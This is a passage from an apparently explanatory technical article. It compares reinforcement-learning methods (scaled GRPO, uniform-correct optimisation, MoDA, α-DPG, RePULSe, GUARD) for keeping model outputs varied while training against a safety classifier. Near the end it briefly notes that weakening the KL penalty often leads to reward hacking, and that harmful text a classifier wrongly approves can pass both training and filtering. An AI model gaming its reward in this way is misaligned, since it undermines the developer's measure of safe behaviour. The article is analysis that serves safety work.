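|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approved answer | 5 | 1.6 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| Second approved answer | 1 | 8 | +0.58 | +2.54 |
| Rejected outputs | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.85 |

The common answer now has a slightly negative advantage, although the classifier approves it. With exact probabilities, training settles only when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 50% each. The scaling also provides a signal when the classifier approves every response in a group, whereas ordinary GRPO provides none. If seven of eight approved responses are refusals, each refusal gets a scaled reward of 1.14 and the remaining answer gets 8, so the update favours the rarer answer.

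Proportional rewards turn differences in score into much smaller differences in probability than the exponential in the tilted distribution does. Two answers scored 0.99 and 0.95 would get nearly equal probabilities whatever the penalty weight. But rejected outputs with small positive scores keep some probability too. With three approved answers scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, and 100 kinds of rejected answer scored 0.05 each, the rejected answers get 63% of the probability. For safety training, the reward should therefore be a label, which gives rejected answers exactly 0.

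The method also depends on a definition of "the same answer". Two long texts are almost never identical, so counting only exact matches would give each response in the group a share of 1/8. This would multiply every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalisation would undo the change. In mathematics, a program can compare final answers, but for safety a developer would need another model to sort responses into kinds, such as refusals, warnings and safer alternatives. Any sorting mistakes would cause errors in the reward. Small groups also limit the correction, because they usually miss rare answers.

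Sinha and colleagues tested the method on grids with several separate regions of equally high reward. In two dimensions, with four such regions, GRPO concentrated on one, while the scaled version found all four and cut the distance from the target distribution by 89%. In four dimensions, with 16 regions, the distance fell by only 29%. They also report less collapse on a reasoning benchmark and in molecule design, with performance at least equal to the baseline.

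The same test included FlowRL, a flow-based method that, like the GFlowNet methods for images, aims to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. In theory, this prevents collapse, but in the two-dimensional grid FlowRL ended up on a single region, as far from the target as GRPO. The result shows that a method can aim for varied outputs and still collapse, though it comes from one toy task in a paper that proposes a competing method, and flow-based training did better in the image experiments.

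### Equal probability for every approved answer

Lochab and colleagues argue that the best policy gives every correct answer the same probability, partly because this makes it robust to rule changes. Suppose a policy has four approved answers and a rule change makes one of them unacceptable. A policy that spreads probability evenly across them keeps 75% of its approved probability whichever answer is ruled out, while a policy that gives one answer 97% keeps only 3% if that answer is ruled out.

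An ordinary entropy bonus is a poor way to spread probability evenly over approved texts, because it also rewards spreading probability over rejected ones. The even policy is the exact optimum only in the limit as the bonus goes to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state that it is the exact optimum for any sufficiently small bonus. For a positive weight $\tau$, each approved text is $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as each rejected one. At $\tau = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so if rejected texts outnumber approved ones by a million to one, the rejected texts still get 98% of the probability.

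Their method, uniform-correct policy optimisation, avoids this by applying the pressure only within the correct set. It modifies GRPO by adding a penalty for unevenness among correct answers. This gives rare correct answers a larger share of the update and common ones a smaller share, while the total weight on correct answers stays the same. On three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive. Pass@64 rose by up to 10 percentage points, on the AIME 2024 competition exam, and the equations used in correct solutions were up to 45% more varied. The training overhead was negligible.

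Giving every approved output the same probability is more dangerous with a safety classifier than with a mathematics checker. A mathematics checker rejects nonsense, but a safety classifier probably approves most strings of random words because they contain nothing harmful. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, so a policy that gave every approved text the same probability would write almost nothing but gibberish. Training for this goal won't go that far, because it can reinforce only what the policy samples, but it would still push the policy towards gibberish.

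Equalising also removes the protection the base model provides against the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the base model produces a good answer once in ten samples and, once in a million samples, a harmful text that the classifier wrongly approves. The filtered model keeps the good answer 100,000 times as likely as the harmful text. Under MARA the two become equally likely at the optimum, and at β = 0.1 the harmful text would receive a bonus of 1.15 whenever the policy sampled it. A developer could reduce both problems by requiring a minimum quality score as well as approval, and by equalising a short list of kinds of answer instead of individual texts.

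### Training separate modes

*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a method called MoDA, which trains one model to play six numbered roles. The system prompt assigns the role, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", and each role answers the same question. A response earns a diversity reward equal to its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five answers. Using the nearest answer prevents a single outlier from earning credit for the whole group. The team chose bare numbers over personas such as "passionate educator" so that training could determine how the roles differ, although personas also worked.

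A model rewarded for giving different answers can earn the reward most easily by being irrelevant or switching languages. MoDA therefore gives the diversity reward only to responses that pass a quality gate, and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and formatting tricks. After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 before. On open-ended prompts, the average distance between answers was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO, a version of DPO that prefers good, unusual answers. Average accuracy on general tasks was also 7 points higher than DivPO's.

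The variety comes from giving the model different role numbers. Without a number, the model returns to its standard behaviour. This suits questions with one right answer, but users whose requests have no role number get no added variety. A service could assign role numbers to those requests at random.

MoDA's quality gate needs changing for use with safety scores. It uses five answers from the original model to set each prompt's threshold, slightly above the score of the worst answer. If the answers to a dangerous prompt had safety scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the threshold halfway along the method's scale would be 0.125. An answer that is almost certainly unsafe could then earn a reward for being original. A fixed safety threshold would avoid this.

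### Matching the filtered model directly

The remedies so far change which distribution is optimal. A second family keeps the filtered model $p_*$ as the target but changes how training approaches it. At small β, KL-penalised training heavily favours approval over variety in any model that can't reach the optimum. The simplest alternative is to minimise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$, which stays finite when the filtered model is the target.

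Fine-tuning on approved samples already minimises forward KL, but it wastes most of its samples when the base model rarely passes. Distributional policy gradients sample from the current policy instead, whose approval rate rises during training. Their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

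This is an ordinary policy gradient in which the ratio of target to current probability, minus 1, replaces the reward. An approved output the policy produces too rarely gets a large positive value, one it produces too often gets a negative value, and a rejected output always gets −1. The same ratio corrects the drift in repeated selection.

Kruszewski and colleagues generalise this to α-DPG, which replaces the value in brackets with

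$$\left(\frac{p_*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1.$$

At α = 0, the divergence is forward KL. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches reverse KL and the ratio has less effect. Every approved output then gets nearly the same value, so the update becomes almost identical to plain REINFORCE with the label as the reward.

In an earlier example, the filtered model assigned probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 to two approved outputs, A and B. Training without a penalty changed the policy's probabilities to 0.88 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.01 for the rejected output C. The table shows how each method would treat a sample of each output, and how fast the log-ratio of A to B would then change in the simple softmax setting with exact gradients.

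| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Change in the log-ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a label | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.008 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | −0.24 | +2.03 | −1 | −0.44 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | −0.13 | +0.74 | −1 | −0.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | −0.003 | +0.011 | −1 | +0.005 |

When α is 0 or 0.5, training moves the policy back toward the original 2-to-1 ratio. At 0.99, A's lead still grows, at about two thirds of the rate under REINFORCE. So a low α counteracts self-reinforcement as well as changing which compromise a limited model converges to.

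The main technical difficulty is variance, because when an approved output has become very rare, its ratio is so large that a single sample can dominate an update. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the value at 10, since training is otherwise unstable when α is 0.5 or less. With the cap, at α = 0, an output at a thousandth of its target probability is reinforced no more strongly per sample than one at an eleventh. The ratio also requires the base model's approval rate, which they estimate from only four samples per problem during training. Using 128 samples collected in advance made no clear difference. The method needs the base model's probability for every sample, which a run without a KL penalty would not have to compute.

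### Results on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a valid proof, and sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 test problems. They measured precision with pass@1 and coverage with pass@256.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
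|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Coverage and precision trade off as the theory predicts. GRPO without a penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but given enough attempts, the model solved a net 11 fewer problems than the base model. For one problem, it produced 16 identical proofs. At α = 0.25, the model solved four more problems than the base model and still improved on a single attempt. Its proofs drew on a much wider range of known results than GRPO's, though a slightly narrower one than the base model's. The entropy of the results used was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 at α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO. These figures include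 failed proofs, so part of the fall may reflect fewer mistakes.

The evidence for choosing α-DPG over simpler methods is weaker. Its lead over GRPO with a KL penalty is 1.5 points, or three test problems. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs does about as well as α-DPG at α = 0.9. Results also vary a lot between neighbouring settings, with pass@256 at 84.5% for α = 0.95, 86.0% for 0.96 and 81.5% for 0.97. The experiment does show that changing a single setting can move a model from varied outputs to precise ones, at least for one model and one task. A strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also prevented the loss of coverage, but it removed most of GRPO's gain in precision.

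Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence, which matters when the model can't match its target exactly. They acknowledge that low values of α may instead help by making training follow a better path. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model stayed varied, the path would be the more likely explanation. This schedule would also be useful for training against a safety classifier, because it would settle the proportions among approved outputs before pushing for a very high approval rate.

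### Coverage against leakage

In the proof experiment, a failed attempt wastes only computing time because Lean catches it, whereas a safety-trained model's output may reach a user even if the classifier would reject it. If the pass@1 figures were approval rates, the most varied policy would fail the classifier on 38% of its outputs and the most precise one on 28%. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to constraints could be more concerning when aligning a model than when proving theorems.

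They also derive a formula that shows where the conflict comes from. If $\mu$ is the policy's approval rate and $\pi_+$ is the policy conditioned on approval, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_\alpha(\pi,p_*)=\frac{1-\mu^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+\mu^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_+,p_*).$$

The first part penalises leakage, the probability that remains on rejected outputs. The second penalises wrong proportions among approved outputs. As α approaches 1, the leakage term grows without limit and the proportions have little effect. As α approaches 0, the leakage term becomes $-\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the probability on approved outputs. This is a very weak penalty for small leaks. Putting 1% of the probability on rejected outputs adds 0.01 nats, and one unsafe output in a million adds a millionth of a nat.

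In the earlier five-output example, one imperfect policy kept the filtered model's proportions among approved outputs but gave 7% of its probability to rejected ones. The other gave only 2% to rejected outputs but put 88% on a single approved output. Under forward KL, their divergences from the filtered model are 0.07 and 0.91, so the varied policy is much closer. The order reverses when α passes about 0.92. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much unsafe output the developer would accept in return for variety, though the value of α gives little indication of that amount.

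When a model's capacity is limited, keeping its outputs varied can greatly lower the approval rate. In the three-token experiment from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the policy could not use the first token when choosing the third, and the best fit in forward KL had an approval rate of only 39%. Reverse-KL training at small β reached nearly 100% by producing the same output almost every time. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, describes a similar pattern in larger experiments. Weakening or replacing the KL penalty can widen coverage, but it often destabilises training, which leads to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy.

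### Training on rare rejected outputs

One response to leakage is to search deliberately for the remaining unsafe outputs, because ordinary policy-gradient training rarely samples them once it has mostly succeeded. Even if only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a service that handles a million requests a day will produce about 100 unsafe outputs daily.

RePULSe, the method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trains a second language model to find these outputs. The second model, called the proposal, learns to imitate the distribution

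$$\sigma(y)\propto\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-\kappa r(y)},$$

which is the current policy tilted toward low rewards. Suppose the policy gives 1 in 10,000 of its probability to outputs scored 0.05 and the rest to outputs scored 0.95. With κ = 10, the tilt makes each rejected output about 8,100 times as likely relative to an approved one, and 45% of samples from σ are then rejected outputs. The proposal only approximates this distribution, so the method reweights its samples to correct for the difference.

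Each training step applies an ordinary REINFORCE update to samples from the policy and directly lowers the policy's log-probability on the reweighted samples from the proposal. Because σ changes with the policy, the search keeps concentrating on the bad outputs that are still most likely. The proposal is trained with forward KL so that it covers as many kinds of bad output as possible, just as others use forward KL to preserve variety.

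In the experiments, RePULSe balanced average reward against the probability of bad outputs better than PPO or REINFORCE did, and its models were more robust to adversarial attacks. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, which roughly doubles the computation. To account for this, the main comparisons gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates.

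The team also tried defining σ with a threshold, so that it contained only outputs below a fixed reward. This worked worse, possibly because the proposal gets no training signal from a batch with no such outputs, whereas a graded score always shows which samples are closer to being bad. This suggests using the classifier's raw score to guide the search for unsafe outputs and its label to set the policy's reward, so that approved answers aren't ranked against each other.

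Lowering the probability of rejected outputs can make the approved ones less varied. In a softmax, most of the probability taken from a rejected output goes to the outputs that were already most likely. If an approved output A is twice as likely as another, B, and rejected outputs have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, ordinary policy gradients increase the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of only 0.00003, because rejected outputs are so rare. The extra term in RePULSe increases it at 0.15 times the weight the developer gives that term, because the proposal keeps supplying rejected outputs. A developer who uses RePULSe would therefore still want a KL penalty of reasonable size, or one of the methods that equalise the probabilities of different kinds of answer.

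### Filtering at deployment

The other response to leakage is to leave some of it in the model and catch it before it reaches the user. The system samples from the trained policy until an output passes the classifier. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) combines this with distributional policy gradients in a method called GUARD.

They argue that training alone can't guarantee approved outputs, since fine-tuning never removes an output completely. Banning tokens during generation does remove outputs, but it distorts the probabilities of those that remain. Suppose a model starts with "very" or "quite" equally often, follows "very" with "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%, and always follows "quite" with "good". Among the base model's texts without "bad", 9% are "very good" and 91% are "quite good". Blocking "bad" at the second step makes both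 50%. Rejecting whole texts and sampling again from the base model gives the correct 9% and 91%, but it is slow when few texts are approved.

GUARD trains a policy to approximate the filtered model and then filters the policy's outputs. If $\pi_+$ is the distribution after filtering and $\mu$ is the policy's approval rate, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi_+)-\log\mu.$$

Training minimises the left side. The first term on the right is the distortion that users see, and the second reflects the number of attempts, which averages $1/\mu$. Neither term can be negative, so lowering their sum limits both.

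In the three-token experiment, the best forward-KL policy was 1.02 nats from the filtered model, and its low approval rate of 0.39 accounts for 0.94 of them. Filtering its outputs would reduce the distance to about 0.08 nats and take an average of 2.6 attempts per approved output. The collapsed policy rarely needs a second attempt, but it was about 6.3 nats from the filtered model, measured in the same direction, and filtering can't restore the answers it has lost. Training hardly helped in this experiment, though, because filtering the untrained base model gives the exact filtered distribution with an average of 2.9 attempts.

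Training matters much more when approval is rare. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text from the language model Gemma-2B to contain the word "amazing". The base model's text met this requirement once in every 435 samples, and the trained policy's once in every 2.4. Their second experiment was closer to safety training because approval depended on a neural classifier's score passing a threshold. A small model had to continue a sad story so that the last sentence scored above 0.98 for positive sentiment. Training reduced the average number of attempts from 200 to 3.3. In both experiments, the filtered outputs were nearly as varied as those of the exact filtered model. In the "amazing" experiment, the average similarity between texts was 0.372, compared with 0.365 for the exact filtered model.

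Prompting the model to meet the condition also raised the approval rate without any training, but similarity rose to 0.488 and "amazing" tended to appear near the start of the text. Filtering the prompted model's outputs would not correct these problems. Kim and colleagues got the best results by using such a prompt only at the beginning, to collect enough approved samples, and then training the policy back toward the filtered model.

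Filtering slows responses, and a real service has to limit the number of attempts. If it stops after eight and then shows a fixed refusal, a policy with a 39% approval rate will produce that refusal for about 2% of requests. On a prompt where only 1% of outputs pass, the refusal appears 92% of the time, so the users with the riskiest questions would mostly see the same sentence. A filter also makes every mistake its classifier makes. If the same classifier supplied the reward, a harmful text that it wrongly approves passes both in training and at deployment, which is a reason to filter with a different one.
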